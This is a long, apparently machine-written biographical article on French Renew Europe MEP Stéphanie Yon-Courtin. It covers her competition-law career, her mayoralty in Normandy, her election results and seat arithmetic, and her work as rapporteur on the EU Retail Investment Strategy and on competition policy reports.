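# Stéphanie Yon-Courtin: from competition lawyer and Normandy mayor to Renew Europe MEP

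## Legal training and work in competition law

Stéphanie Yon-Courtin is a French politician and former competition lawyer who has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since July 2019. She belongs to Renaissance, President Emmanuel Macron's party, and sits with Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal and centrist group. *Stéphanie YON-COURTIN*, her official European Parliament profile, lists her as vice-chair of the fisheries committee (PECH), a full member of the economic and monetary affairs committee (ECON) and a substitute on the internal market and consumer protection committee (IMCO).

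Competition law is meant to keep companies competing with one another. It forbids cartels, in which rivals agree on prices or share out customers, and abuse of a dominant position, for instance when a large company sells below cost until a smaller rival gives up. Authorities enforce both bans after the fact, mostly with fines, but they review mergers in advance. Companies whose sales pass certain thresholds must announce a planned merger and wait for clearance, and the authority can insist on changes or refuse. Under EU state aid rules, the European Commission also checks whether a government's subsidies to a company distort trade between member states.

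An MEP's influence over such law depends a good deal on the jobs she holds in the Parliament. Members sit by political group, not by country. The group leaders and the Parliament's president decide what each committee covers and who sits on it, according to Le guide du pouvoir's *Les députés européens élus en France* (2022), a directory on the website of the Parliament's Paris office. Committees examine a bill in detail before the full Parliament votes. The committee in charge picks a rapporteur, who drafts its changes to the text and leads the negotiation. Each of the other groups names a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill and negotiate over it. If the bill touches a second committee's field, that committee can send advice. The opinion rapporteur who drafts this advice has a real role but does not lead the negotiation.

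Yon-Courtin is Renew's coordinator in ECON, according to *Stéphanie Yon-Courtin*, a biography from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor. Each group has one coordinator in each committee. The coordinators share out the files, so each has a large say in who becomes rapporteur on each file. Yon-Courtin is also a substitute in IMCO, where she takes part in the work but votes only in place of an absent full member.

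### From Caen to the Paris Bar

According to Le guide du pouvoir, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin was born in Coutances, in the Norman department of Manche, on 28 March 1974. The fullest account of her training, *Stéphanie Yon-Courtin* by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, lists "a Master's degree in law from the Universities of Caen and Bristol". That could mean one joint degree or two separate ones.

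Her other master's degree is from Brussels. CERRE lists it as European law at the "University of Brussels", while OECD's *Stéphanie Yon-Courtin*, an undated speaker's biography, lists it as European business law at the Institute of European Studies. These descriptions are compatible, since a university institute can award a degree in the university's name. But two universities in Brussels could be meant, one French-speaking and one Dutch-speaking, and neither biography makes clear which one she attended.

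She then spent nearly two years at the European Commission in the late 1990s. The Commission is the EU's executive and also its competition authority. It investigates cartels and abuses that affect trade between member states, rules on the largest cross-border mergers and polices state aid. CERRE and EIOPA describe her as a "jurist" there and the OECD as a "legal expert", but none of them names her department. She may have worked on competition, but the Commission also employs lawyers on farming, trade, public procurement and much else.

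"Jurist" is a literal translation of the French *juriste*, a person with legal training who works for an organisation. An *avocat* belongs to a bar and can represent clients in court. Yon-Courtin became an avocat in 2004, when she joined the Paris Bar. The biographies list nothing for several years between her time at the Commission and 2004, and an avocat's professional training would account for only part of that gap.

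She worked at two international law firms, Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer and Allen & Overy. An undated profile in a professional directory, *Stéphanie Yon-Courtin*, lists her first at Freshfields' Paris office and "later" at Allen & Overy, working on both French and European competition law. According to Legal 500, a guide that ranks law firms, Freshfields' competition team in France now handles merger cases before the French authority and the Commission, investigations that run in several countries at once, lawsuits for damages, and state aid. The team's mix of work may have been different twenty years ago, though the core of competition practice has not changed much. Allen & Overy, which merged with the American firm Shearman & Sterling in 2024, competed for the same kind of client.

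A competition lawyer in a firm like these represents companies before the competition authority. She prepares the file that a merging company has to submit and defends clients after a dawn raid. She also argues over how broadly to define the market, since a company with half of a narrow market may have only a twentieth of a broad one. Much of her other work is advising on contracts, for example to make sure a supplier doesn't fix the price at which shops resell its goods.

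The biographies contain no dates for her time at either firm, and no clients or cases. If she practised at both as an avocat, both jobs fit into about three years, because she had moved to competition enforcement by 2007.

### Adviser to Bruno Lasserre

In 2007 she became adviser for international affairs to Bruno Lasserre, the president of the French competition authority. It was then called the Conseil de la concurrence, although biographies call it the Autorité de la concurrence throughout her time there. A notice from the Autorité (2009) set the transfer of powers for 2 March 2009, when the new board would first meet, and its *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010) confirms that the Autorité succeeded the Conseil on that date. The authority's powers changed, but Lasserre remained president.

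In the foreword to the Conseil de la concurrence's *Rapport annuel 2007* (2008), Lasserre counted 130 staff, about fifty of whom investigated cases, and put the German and British equivalents at three times that. Unlike most of its foreign counterparts, the Conseil had to deal with every admissible complaint, and Lasserre reckoned that it therefore issued five to ten times as many decisions as other European authorities. In 2007 it punished anticompetitive practices in 24 decisions, with fines totalling €221 million.

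The 2009 reform gave the new Autorité control over mergers, with a dedicated department to review them. The initial review takes 25 working days, starting the day after the complete file arrives. If serious doubts remain, an in-depth examination of 65 working days follows. The companies can offer concessions at either stage. Both periods can be suspended in certain cases, so the process may take longer. The Autorité also gained the right to study a whole sector on its own initiative and to publish recommendations to the government. It used its advisory powers heavily from the start, issuing 62 opinions in 2009, compared with 63 decisions in contentious cases.

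The biographies give only her title, international adviser, so her duties have to be inferred from the authority's obligations at the time.

The closest of these were to Brussels. A regulation in force since May 2004, which the Conseil reprinted in its 2007 report, lets national authorities apply the EU's bans on cartels and abuse of dominance alongside the Commission. A national authority must inform the Commission in writing before or immediately after its first formal investigative step in such a case, and again at least thirty days before it orders a company to end an infringement. Authorities can share evidence with each other, including confidential documents. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, national authorities lose their power to apply the EU bans in that case, though the Commission must first consult any authority already working on it. An authority's president needs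 staff who know what colleagues in Brussels, Bonn or Rome are planning.

Isabelle de Silva, a later president of the Autorité, told The Antitrust Source (2019) that the agency spent quite a lot of time on cooperation in three bodies: the European Competition Network, which joins the Commission and the national authorities; the International Competition Network (ICN), a worldwide forum of competition agencies; and the OECD. She said the French had invested heavily in the ICN since its creation. In his foreword to the 2007 report, Lasserre also mentions work with lawyers in the ICN and the hope of winning more credit for the French approach "à Bruxelles ou à l'international". An adviser on this international work would normally draft the president's positions and speeches, prepare papers for meetings and keep up contacts with foreign agencies.

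Yon-Courtin may have done less EU work than her later career suggests. A staff notice from the Autorité de la concurrence shows that Sarah Subrémon, a lawyer who came from the Commission, joined the president's staff in the same year as adviser for institutional and *European* affairs. The obvious division of work would have left Yon-Courtin with the worldwide forum, the OECD and contacts with agencies outside the EU, but in such a small office the division was probably not strict.

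The 2007 annual report lists a "Stéphanie Yon" among its contributors. She is almost certainly the same person, since Yon-Courtin's parliamentary e-mail address in Le guide du pouvoir uses that shorter name.

Sources differ on when Yon-Courtin left the Autorité. CERRE, EIOPA and the directory profile give 2011, while others give 2010. The agreement on 2011 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the CERRE and EIOPA texts share whole sentences and presumably draw on one biography. Competition Policy International's *Marianne Faessel*, a short profile of another lawyer, dates Faessel's arrival at the Autorité to September 2010, as adviser for international affairs in the president's office, the same post Yon-Courtin had held. This suggests a handover that autumn, though two advisers could have overlapped, or Yon-Courtin could have stayed into 2011 in another role. Her absence from the list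 of contributors to the 2009 report doesn't help settle the date, because Subrémon, who was still at the Autorité, is missing from it too. The evidence supports an end date of 2010 or 2011, with 2010 slightly more likely for the adviser's post.

### Paris or Normandy?

Yon-Courtin appears to have practised competition law in Paris rather than Normandy, although short descriptions sometimes call her "a competition lawyer in Normandy". She belonged to the Paris Bar, and a French avocat joins the bar of the place where she has her office. Freshfields employed her in Paris, and Allen & Overy's French office and the competition authority were also there. She comes from Normandy, studied there and went into politics there, as mayor of Saint-Contest, near Caen, from 2014.

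If the description has a basis, it lies in the years between her time at the authority and her becoming mayor, roughly 2011 to 2014, but there is no record of her legal work in that period. Le guide du pouvoir lists nothing between the two posts in its career summary. She may have practised or advised companies around Caen during those years.

She may have had professional ties in the region by then. Her declaration of interests, signed on 30 August 2024 for the HATVP, the French authority that oversees the interests of public officials, lists an unpaid role as a foreign trade adviser in Normandy from December 2013 to December 2019. These advisers are volunteers, usually business people with experience abroad, who help local companies export and report to the government on foreign markets. The role would suit a lawyer with her background, but it isn't legal practice. The declaration can't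 fill the rest of the gap, because the form covers only activities at the time of the election or in the five years before it.

The declaration does show one last, small return to legal work, as a consultant from May to December 2019 through two companies, Altorem and Cadres en Mission. Both offer *portage salarial*, a French arrangement in which a consultant finds her own clients while a company formally employs her, invoices them and pays her a salary out of the fees. The arrangement began in the month of the European election and ended about half a year after she took her seat. Her net pay from it for 2019 was zero. Perhaps she signed up in case she wasn't elected and never took on a paid assignment, but the declaration doesn't explain this.

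French rules keep a practising avocat out of most salaried jobs outside a law firm, so she had probably stopped practising by the spring of 2019 at the latest. This is consistent with CERRE and EIOPA, which both describe her as a *former* lawyer. Her practice as an avocat is reasonably well documented only from 2004 to 2007. The longer stretch of her known competition work, three or four years, was for the authority. She has since returned to the subject as a legislator, most recently with a draft resolution on EU competition policy in February 2026, which Agence Europe covered in *Stéphanie Yon-Courtin advocates a competition framework that allows for European champions*.

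## Local office in Normandy and the elections of 2019 and 2024

Yon-Courtin entered politics in Saint-Contest, a commune of a few thousand people on the north-western edge of Caen. In France, the elected municipal council chooses the mayor from among its members. Saint-Contest's council chose her in April 2014, and she served until 28 June 2019. The European Digital SME Alliance's *Member of the European Parliament Stéphanie Yon-Courtin*, an undated biography from an association of small technology firms, also gives 2019 as the end of her term.

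A French mayor prepares the commune's budget, carries out the council's decisions and manages its staff. As an agent of the state, the mayor also keeps the civil register and organises elections. The job is more limited on the edge of a city. Saint-Contest belongs to Caen la mer, a joint authority for Caen and the surrounding communes, which runs the area's public transport and much of its planning.

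From April 2015 she also sat on the departmental council of Calvados. Departments pay for several of the main welfare benefits, protect children at risk, and maintain lower secondary schools and most country roads. She was one of the council's vice-presidents, who normally take charge of a policy area on the president's behalf. The heading in her HATVP declaration lists her as vice-president until June 2021, but according to a comment underneath, she was an ordinary councillor from July 2019.

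The department also gave her the presidency of LABÉO, a group of public laboratories that test food, water and farm animals. According to the declaration, this unpaid post was tied to her seat on the departmental council, and she held it from June 2015 to December 2021. Her council seat ended six months earlier, in June 2021. She may have stayed on until LABÉO's board had a new president.

Outside elected office, she founded Caen les femmes, an association that connects and supports women in the area. The 2024 declaration lists her as its president, also an unpaid role.

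### The rule on combining mandates

For decades French politicians routinely held a seat in a parliament and ran a town or a department at the same time. A law of 14 February 2014 ended this for MEPs, starting with the election of 2019. An MEP can no longer be a mayor or deputy mayor, or the president or a vice-president of a departmental or regional council. Under an older limit that still applies, an MEP may keep only one ordinary council seat, whether regional, departmental or municipal (seats in the smallest communes did not count in 2019).

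Supporters of the ban argued that running a town and making law are both full-time jobs, and that a mayor who sits in a parliament will be tempted to legislate for her town. Opponents feared that lawmakers without local responsibilities would lose touch with the people their laws affect. Both arguments are probably stronger for MEPs than for members of the National Assembly, because MEPs spend much of the week in Brussels or Strasbourg and French MEPs have no local constituency to return to.

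The rule explains nearly everything Yon-Courtin gave up in 2019. She had to stop serving as mayor and as vice-president of the department. She could remain an ordinary departmental councillor, and did, but she was allowed only one council seat. She would therefore have had to leave Saint-Contest's municipal council too, and her declaration shows no municipal seat after her election to the Parliament.

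The dates also fit. A new MEP has thirty days from the official announcement of the results to give up a forbidden post. The results were officially announced on 29 May 2019 (Ministère de l'Intérieur, 2019), so the deadline was 28 June, the day her time as mayor ended.

The exception is LABÉO, which she continued to preside over for more than two years as an MEP. It is a *groupement d'intérêt public*, a body through which several public authorities run a service together. The ban covers a list of named offices that does not appear to include the presidency of such a body.

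### A seat on the regional council

In June 2021 she moved from the departmental council to the regional council of Normandy. France held elections for both councils on the same two Sundays, and as an MEP she could not have sat on both.

The regional council has 102 members, including 21 from Calvados, according to Région Normandie's *Assemblée plénière*. They meet at least once a quarter to vote on the budget and set the main lines of policy. The region's work includes upper secondary schools, vocational training, rail, support for business, and EU funds. Between meetings, the president, Hervé Morin, and fifteen vice-presidents hold most of the power and set and carry out policy, according to Région Normandie. The 2014 law bars Yon-Courtin from all sixteen posts while she is an MEP.

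She can still work on the region's proposals in committee. Ten committees examine them before each full meeting, and a councillor can be a full member of only one. Région Normandie's *Les commissions intérieures* lists her as a full member of the committee on Europe, international affairs and the region's appeal to outsiders, which covers EU funds. Nicolas Bay, a far-right MEP, sits on it too. She is also an invited member of the committee on agriculture and fisheries. The work of both committees overlaps with hers in the European Parliament.

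She most likely won the seat on Laurent Bonnaterre's list, the official list of President Macron's party, La République en Marche. By the 2021 election, she had been an MEP for Macron's camp for two years. Seven lists stood in Normandy that year, according to *Electoral Bulletins of the European Union*, a series from the Paris think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques. Stéphanie Kerbarh led a dissident La République en Marche list. Yon-Courtin's party membership doesn't prove that she ran with Bonnaterre, because Morin, a centrist who led the outgoing centre-right majority, could also have recruited from Macron's side.

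It is unclear whether she stood in the municipal elections of March 2026, but she does not seem to have returned as mayor of Saint-Contest. A press file from Caen la mer (2026), issued after those elections, lists Jean-Marc Philippe, who succeeded her as mayor in 2019, for the commune. She could legally have run for an ordinary council seat there or in another commune, but if she had won, she would have had to choose between that seat and her seat on the regional council.

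### From The Republicans to Macron's list

Yon-Courtin came to Macron's camp from the centre-right. She belonged to The Republicans, the main conservative party, from 2015 to 2018. She may have been a conservative before then, since the party was called the UMP until 2015. Before the 2017 legislative election, she sought the party's nomination for a seat in Calvados, but she did not enter the National Assembly.

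Many conservatives made the same move around that time. Macron won the presidency in May 2017 and appointed Édouard Philippe, the mayor of Le Havre and a member of The Republicans, as prime minister. In December The Republicans chose Laurent Wauquiez, from the party's right wing, as leader, and several prominent moderates left. Yon-Courtin's departure in 2018 fits this pattern. She was a pro-European lawyer from Normandy, Philippe's home region, and her work in competition law had given her a professional interest in the EU.

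That is an inference from the timing. The reasons she gave were more about the European seat than the change of party. At the end of March 2019, as a candidate, she told the regional daily Ouest-France that she wanted to be "useful" to Europe and "connected" to her home area. The first aim suits someone who had worked at the European Commission. For the second, the law allowed her to do little more than keep a council seat in Calvados.

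In 2019, "Renaissance" was only the name of the joint list she stood on, which her new party, La République en Marche, had formed with the centrist MoDem and smaller partners. The party itself took the name in 2022, so short biographies that place her in "Renaissance since 2019" are using its later name.

### The 2019 election

France elects all its MEPs from the same national lists, so nobody is elected as the member for Normandy. It used this system from 1979 to 1999. For the next three elections, it was divided into eight large regions, each with its own lists. It returned to a single national constituency in 2019.

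The lists are closed, so voters can't move a candidate up or down. If a list wins ten seats, its first ten candidates take them. Women and men must alternate. A candidate's chances depend on how well the list does and where the party places her on it, and being popular at home does little to change either.

Yon-Courtin was 13th on the Renaissance list, behind Nathalie Loiseau, a former minister for Europe, and Pascal Canfin, a former Green. The list received 22.42% of the vote and came second to Marine Le Pen's far-right National Rally, which had 23.34%. Renaissance won 23 of France's 79 seats, according to the Ministère de l'Intérieur. Five of the 79 seats, including two of Renaissance's, became available only when the United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020.

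None of this affected a candidate in 13th place, because the list won ten more seats than that candidate needed. With the other lists' votes unchanged, Renaissance could have fallen to about 11% of the vote, half of what it won, before losing its 13th seat.

### The thirteenth seat in 2024

She was 13th again in June 2024, this time on Besoin d'Europe, the joint list of Renaissance and its allies. The position was far less safe than in 2019. The list won 14.60% of the vote and 13 seats, according to the European Parliament's *Results by national party* (2024), so she took the last one. France had 81 seats in total, two more than in 2019.

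Only five of the 13 MEPs elected belonged to Renaissance itself, and the rest came from allied parties or had no party. Eleven of the 13, including Yon-Courtin, had already won seats in 2019.

A list needs at least 5% of the valid votes to win any seats, and seven lists reached that threshold in 2024. The highest-average method allocates the seats among them one at a time. For each seat, every list's vote is divided by the number of seats it already has plus one, and the list with the highest result wins the seat. Its vote is then divided by a larger number for the next seat, which lowers its result. Percentages work as well as vote counts because only the order of the results matters.

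Take The Republicans, with 7.25%. Their bid for a first seat was 7.25, for a second 7.25/2 = 3.63, and for a sixth 7.25/6 = 1.208. They won that sixth seat. Their bid for a seventh was 7.25/7 = 1.036, which was slightly too low. The same calculation for all seven lists gives these figures:

| List | Share of vote (%) | Seats | Bid for last seat won | Bid for one more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| National Rally | 31.37 | 30 | 1.046 | 1.012 |
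| Besoin d'Europe | 14.60 | 13 | 1.123 | 1.043 |
| Réveiller l'Europe (Socialists and Place publique) | 13.83 | 13 | 1.064 | 0.988 |
| La France insoumise | 9.89 | 9 | 1.099 | 0.989 |
| The Republicans | 7.25 | 6 | 1.208 | 1.036 |
| Les Écologistes | 5.50 | 5 | 1.100 | 0.917 |
| La France fière (Reconquête and allies) | 5.47 | 5 | 1.094 | 0.912 |

The last of the 81 seats to be filled was the National Rally's 30th, which had the lowest winning quotient, 1.046. Yon-Courtin's seat, the last her list won, had a quotient of 14.60/13 = 1.123, so it was filled earlier.

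Yon-Courtin would have lost her seat if Besoin d'Europe had won less than 13 × 7.25/7 = 13.46% of the vote while every other list kept the same share. Its bid for a 13th seat would then have fallen below the highest unsuccessful bid from a rival list, the 1.036 from The Republicans, her old party, for a seventh seat. Besoin d'Europe had about 1.1 points to spare, or roughly 280,000 votes.

This assumes that the lost votes did not go to any list with a chance of a seat. If they had all gone to The Republicans, the answer would hardly change. A small shift would have given The Republicans a seventh seat, taken from the National Rally, whose 30th seat was the most marginal. Yon-Courtin would have lost her seat to the National Rally only after a shift of about 1.0 points.

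Besoin d'Europe was much closer to winning a 14th seat than to losing its 13th. Its percentage of the vote divided by 14 was 1.043, against the 1.046 that won the National Rally its 30th seat. Another 0.04 percentage points, or around 10,000 of the nearly 25 million valid votes, would have given Besoin d'Europe a 14th. La France fière cleared the 5% threshold by less than half a point. If it had failed, its five seats would have gone to other lists, the first of them to Besoin d'Europe.

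Even if the list had won 12 seats, she could still have returned to the Parliament later. When a French MEP leaves, the next candidate on the same list takes the seat, and she would have been first in line.

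## Committee seats, group roles and financial legislation

Yon-Courtin has sat on ECON, the committee that handles banking, insurance and investment law, since July 2019, when she joined as a vice-chair. Most of her other posts changed between her two terms.

| Body | First term, 2019–2024 | Second term, since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ECON | Vice-chair July 2019 to October 2022, then full member; Renew coordinator by March 2024 | Full member; Renew coordinator |
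| IMCO | Substitute | Substitute |
| PECH | Substitute from 2020 | Vice-chair |
| Subcommittee on tax | Substitute | None listed |
| Delegation for relations with Canada | Chair | Member |
| Delegation for relations with the United States | Member | None listed |

The OECD's biography, written when she was vice-chair of ECON, lists the tax and United States seats, but her Parliament profile listed neither in spring 2026. She most likely still holds the posts on that profile, though the Parliament will redistribute committee posts in January 2027, halfway through the term.

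It is less clear when she became Renew's coordinator in ECON. Renew Europe's *Retail Investment Strategy* (2024) gives her that title on 20 March 2024. She may have taken over in autumn 2022, because Luis Garicano, the Spanish economist who had been coordinator, left the Parliament that summer and she gave up the vice-chair in October. Investment Officer, a trade publication for fund professionals, still captioned her as vice-chair in March 2024.

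If she did exchange the post of vice-chair for that of coordinator, she gained influence. A vice-chair runs meetings when the chair is away and helps to organise the committee's work, but has no special say over who writes a law. In most committees, each group gets points in proportion to its size, and its coordinator uses them to claim reports. A major law takes more points than a report with no legal force. The coordinator then chooses who writes the reports the group has won, picks its shadow rapporteurs for the other files and recommends how its members should vote.

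As a substitute in IMCO, Yon-Courtin can't count on having a vote, but she can propose amendments and even become rapporteur.

### Earlier work on finance

In her first term, according to the OECD, she was Renew's shadow rapporteur on a 2020 report about the Capital Markets Union, the EU's long-running plan to make it easier for savings to flow across borders into companies. Politicians now usually call the plan the Savings and Investments Union.

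She was also Renew's shadow rapporteur for the review of Solvency II, the EU law that sets how much capital insurers must hold against possible losses. EIOPA lists her in that role. CERRE lists her as rapporteur, but the rapporteur was Markus Ferber, a German conservative.

### The Retail Investment Strategy

Her largest file as rapporteur is the Retail Investment Strategy, a package of rules on how firms sell investments to households. The Commission published it on 24 May 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament ECON Committee debate on Retail Investment package draft report* (2023). The package consisted of a directive that would amend several existing investment and insurance laws and a shorter regulation on product information documents.

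EU households keep around €10 trillion in the bank, according to a Commission figure cited in *Kapitalmärkte*, a report by the German news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The Commission wanted more of that money invested, and it thought people would be more willing to invest if they could trust the advice and compare the costs.

The hardest argument was over commissions, which EU law calls inducements. Suppose a customer puts €10,000 into a fund that charges 1.5%, or €150, a year. If the fund manager passes half of this to the bank that sold the fund, the bank earns €75 every year the customer stays invested. An index fund that charges 0.2% collects only €20 a year, so it can't pay the bank nearly as much. The bank therefore has a reason to recommend the more expensive fund even if the cheaper one would suit the customer better.

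The Netherlands and the United Kingdom banned such commissions in 2013, as the Austrian Social Democrat Evelyn Regner pointed out in a statement from her party (SPÖ, 2026). Customers there pay for advice directly. The Commission proposed banning commissions only on "execution-only" sales, in which the customer picks a product without advice.

Yon-Courtin's draft report, published at the start of October 2023, opposed even the partial ban on commissions, according to Agence Europe's *Retail investment strategy, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin's report opposes partial ban on commissions*. AMAFI, a French association of financial firms, reported in *MiFID II and PRIIPs* that it had met her during the negotiations and backed her position.

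Her main argument has been that Europeans mostly rely on advice when they invest, and that it must stay affordable and available outside the big cities. This has some merit, since a saver with €5,000 may not want to pay a few hundred euros for a consultation, and many advisers lost interest in customers with small sums after the British ban. But it is a much better argument against a full ban on commissions than against the Commission's partial one, which applied where the customer received no advice. Defending commissions on those sales requires arguing that they help pay for something else the customer values, such as a bank's branches or a cheap online platform.

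### Consumer criticism and the 2024 votes

Consumer campaigners worried that the Parliament was weakening the package. Shortly before the committee vote, Yon-Courtin told Investment Officer that they need not worry. According to the magazine, she wanted to secure the less controversial protections by keeping the financial industry comfortable.

ECON approved her report on 20 March 2024 by 32 votes to 21, with one abstention, according to Agence Europe's *Retail investment, MEPs adopt position despite major differences of opinion*. The S&D Group said in *Conservatives and liberals join forces with far right against small investors* that her compromise would "seriously harm small investors".

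A committee's text normally becomes the Parliament's negotiating position without a further vote, unless at least 71 MEPs object. The Social Democrats objected, complaining in the S&D Group's *S&Ds contest harmful deal on the new EU retail investment law* that the partial ban was completely gone. The full Parliament still backed her text on 23 April by 352 votes to 250, with 21 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts its position on Retail Investment Strategy*.

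EFAMA, the European association of fund managers, thought the Commission had focused too much on commissions and costs. In *European Parliament proposes measures that significantly improve the Retail Investment Strategy* (2024), it praised the position reached under Yon-Courtin's leadership for keeping personal advice affordable.

### The deal of December 2025

Negotiations with the governments began only in April 2025, because the subject was politically sensitive and the EU elections had intervened, according to *Investor protection*, a page by the investment bank association AFME. In July the two sides agreed on rules for "finfluencers", people who promote investments on social media, according to Agence Europe's *Retail investment progress made on rules governing finfluencers*. They agreed on supervision in September. Yon-Courtin told Agence Europe that the most political subjects, including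 commissions and value for money, were still to come.

Under a deal reached on 18 December, firms could keep receiving commissions if these improved the service and the firms controlled conflicts of interest, according to the European Parliament's *Deal on new measures to boost citizens' investments in financial markets*. Customers would also be able to tell commissions apart from other fees.

The new test might not have changed much in practice. Andreas Stepnitzka of EFAMA wrote in *The illusion of the finish line* (2026) that it replaced the requirement to enhance the "quality" of a service with one to provide "tangible benefits". Policymakers had assured the industry that the new wording would make no substantial difference. If they were right, the consumer side gained little on the issue it cared about most.

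The negotiators also dropped the Commission's separate "best interests" test. It would have made advisers consider cost, in addition to checking that a product was suitable given the customer's knowledge, finances, goals and ability to bear losses. An expensive fund can be suitable even when a much cheaper one would do the same job. Yon-Courtin's office called the removal a "very positive" simplification, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament EU Council agreement on retail investment package*.

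Value for money was the main protection left. The Commission had wanted European supervisors to publish benchmarks for cost and performance. A firm whose product compared badly would have had to show that its costs were justified before selling it to the public. The deal kept the duty to justify costs, but investment firms would compare a fund with a group of similar products instead of a published benchmark. For insurance-based investments, EIOPA would draw up benchmarks but not publish them, according to *EU RIS Trilogues* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. National supervisors could use them to spot poor products. The governments had wanted changes too, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from Yon-Courtin.

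The text set nine criteria for choosing similar products to compare, including risk, strategy, recommended holding period and whether a manager actively picks the investments. Stepnitzka objected that few funds match on all nine, so there are often none to compare. He also warned that some funds marked as poor performers over five years in early trials had then done well. He works for the industry that the rules would have constrained, but his first objection can be checked by counting the funds that match, and regulators would have had to loosen the criteria.

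Karel Lannoo of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, also criticised the deal, arguing in *The Savings and Investment Union has had a bad start* (2026) that it formally permitted conflicts of interest and was too complex for a law meant to simplify.

### Why the directive fell

Germany, France, Poland, the Czech Republic and Luxembourg were also uneasy. They had set eight conditions for approving the text, including on commissions, value for money and bureaucracy, according to *Member states split over EU retail strategy* (Mitra, 2026). They thought the final version met these conditions poorly or not at all, but their ambassadors let it through in early June 2026. ECON then approved it, and Stepnitzka wrote in July that the remaining votes were formalities.

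On 12 November 2026 the full Parliament adopted the regulation on information documents and rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286. Eight MEPs switching sides would have saved it. (Renew Europe gives the margin as 15 votes rather than 14.)

Most of the opposition came from the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung. But those groups have only about 235 members, so at least 65 or so of the votes against must have come from other members.

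The opponents objected for very different reasons. Regner said her group could not support a text without even a partial ban on commissions or a best-interests test. Ferber, Yon-Courtin's counterpart on Solvency II, thought the text added another layer of regulation and told the Commission to start again. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, regretted the missing ban but also thought the directive would have overloaded consumers with information.

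EFAMA had turned against the package by then. According to Mulder (2026), it asked MEPs in an open letter to reject the directive. Mulder was writing in *EU Friday*, a lobbying consultant's newsletter that is openly hostile to the fund industry on this subject. Mulder also cites BETTER FINANCE, which represents individual investors and thought even the weakened deal was better than the existing rules.

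Yon-Courtin's strategy of accommodating the industry worked in 2024 but failed in 2026. Dropping the partial ban helped her win a majority on the right but lost her the left's support, which left her without enough votes when part of the right lost patience with the complexity. A tougher text might also have failed, because the Parliament elected in June 2024 is further to the right than the previous one, and a ban on commissions would probably have lost more votes than it gained.

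The directive could still pass. The Parliament has finished its first reading and the file is now with the Council, which represents the national governments, according to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), a note from the Parliament's research service. The Council could adopt its own version and send it back for a second reading. The voting rule would then favour Yon-Courtin, because rejecting or amending the Council's text takes a majority of all 720 MEPs, not just of those voting. That is 361 votes, and only 300 MEPs opposed the directive in November. But the governments would first have to agree on a text, and several of them did not much like the last one.

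### What survived

The regulation that passed changes the key information document, a short standard form that firms must give people considering certain investment products, such as funds and life insurance policies with an investment element. The document will show risks, costs and expected returns more prominently, and a new section called "Product at a glance" will explain the essentials in simpler terms. In Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), Yon-Courtin said the new section would help people without "a master's degree in finance".

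A clearer form may help people who read it, but it doesn't change the seller's incentives. The customer in the earlier example would see the 1.5% charge more easily, but the bank would still earn more by recommending that fund.

The failed directive included rules on finfluencers. Investment firms would have needed a written contract with anyone they paid to promote their products online, and control over what that person did. Yon-Courtin called the loss of these rules a "gift to online scammers" and promised to keep fighting for them. They have a fair chance of returning, since Ferber also wants the Commission to keep them in any new proposal.

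### Fisheries and Normandy

Her role as vice-chair of the fisheries committee (PECH) is more closely connected to Normandy, where she was a mayor. The committee works on the EU's fishing rules and its fishing agreements with non-EU countries, although national ministers set the yearly catch limits without the Parliament.

The clearest link with Normandy is access to British and Channel Island waters. Boats from Granville and other ports in Manche, the department where she was born, have long fished around Jersey. After Brexit they needed licences, which required proof that they had fished there before, and in May 2021 dozens of French boats protested outside the island's main harbour. Yon-Courtin was then a substitute in PECH. She was a vice-chair by May 2025, when the EU and the United Kingdom agreed to extend access to each other's waters until 2038. Her part in these disputes is unclear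 but was probably limited, because the Commission negotiates with London for all member states. An MEP on the committee can question the Commission about the talks and argue for her region's ports.

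## Positions on competition, digital markets and AI

Yon-Courtin has set out her views on competition most fully in the Parliament's annual competition reports. Each year MEPs pass a resolution on how the Commission has used its competition powers and what it should do next. The resolution is not binding, but the Commission can see from it what kind of reform would win a majority. She was rapporteur for the reports on 2019, 2023 and 2025. Her drafts are a better guide to her opinions than the final texts, because the other political groups amend a report before the vote.

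### From strengthening the law to European champions

In late January 2020, while ECON was working on the first of these reports, she told Agence Europe that "we should not revolutionise competition law" but could strengthen it. This was a cautious position for a member of Macron's camp. After the Commission blocked a merger between Alstom and Siemens's rail business a year earlier, the French and German governments had demanded looser merger rules so that Europe could build what supporters call European champions, companies big enough to compete with Chinese and American rivals.

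The Parliament adopted her report in June 2020 by 521 votes to 41, with 126 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Competition policy and industrial policy can contribute to building European sovereignty*. MEPs asked the Commission to check whether its "failing firm" defence was still fit for purpose. This defence allows a company to buy a competitor that would otherwise go out of business, even if the merger would normally be unacceptable. The pandemic had made such situations much more common.

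European champions were already a point of dispute. Sven Giegold, a German Green MEP, objected to weakening the competition rules to promote them. He complained that Yon-Courtin, the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats had a comfortable majority for the idea. Her support for European champions therefore predates 2026, and her position has changed mostly in emphasis since 2020.

Her report on 2023 dealt more with digital markets. MEPs adopted it in January 2024 by 481 votes to 42, with 93 abstentions, and urged the Commission to act against predatory takeovers and cartels, according to Agence Europe's *Fair competition, adapting to digital age and Europe's strategic autonomy* (2024).

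In February 2026 she made champions a main theme of her draft on 2025. She argued that Europe's lack of critical mass in strategic sectors was an obstacle and that the rules should not hinder companies that could provide that scale, Agence Europe reported. The timing mattered because the Commission was about to revise its merger guidelines.

ECON approved the report on 3 June by 41 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for a European competition policy*. The committee still called the emergence of European champions a "strategic imperative", but it removed a reference to "European preference", the idea that public money should favour European suppliers. It also wanted merger control to take account of international market definitions, which can make a merger between large European companies look harmless to competition.

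The full Parliament made the text more cautious on 7 July. The European Parliament's final resolution, *Competition policy* (2026), calls "scaling up within the single market" the strategic imperative and drops the passage on international market definitions. Its chapter on mergers mentions "EU champions" once, in inverted commas. MEPs added that not all companies need to grow and that scale should come mainly from fair competition. They also said that worries about Europe's competitiveness do not show that its competition policy has failed.

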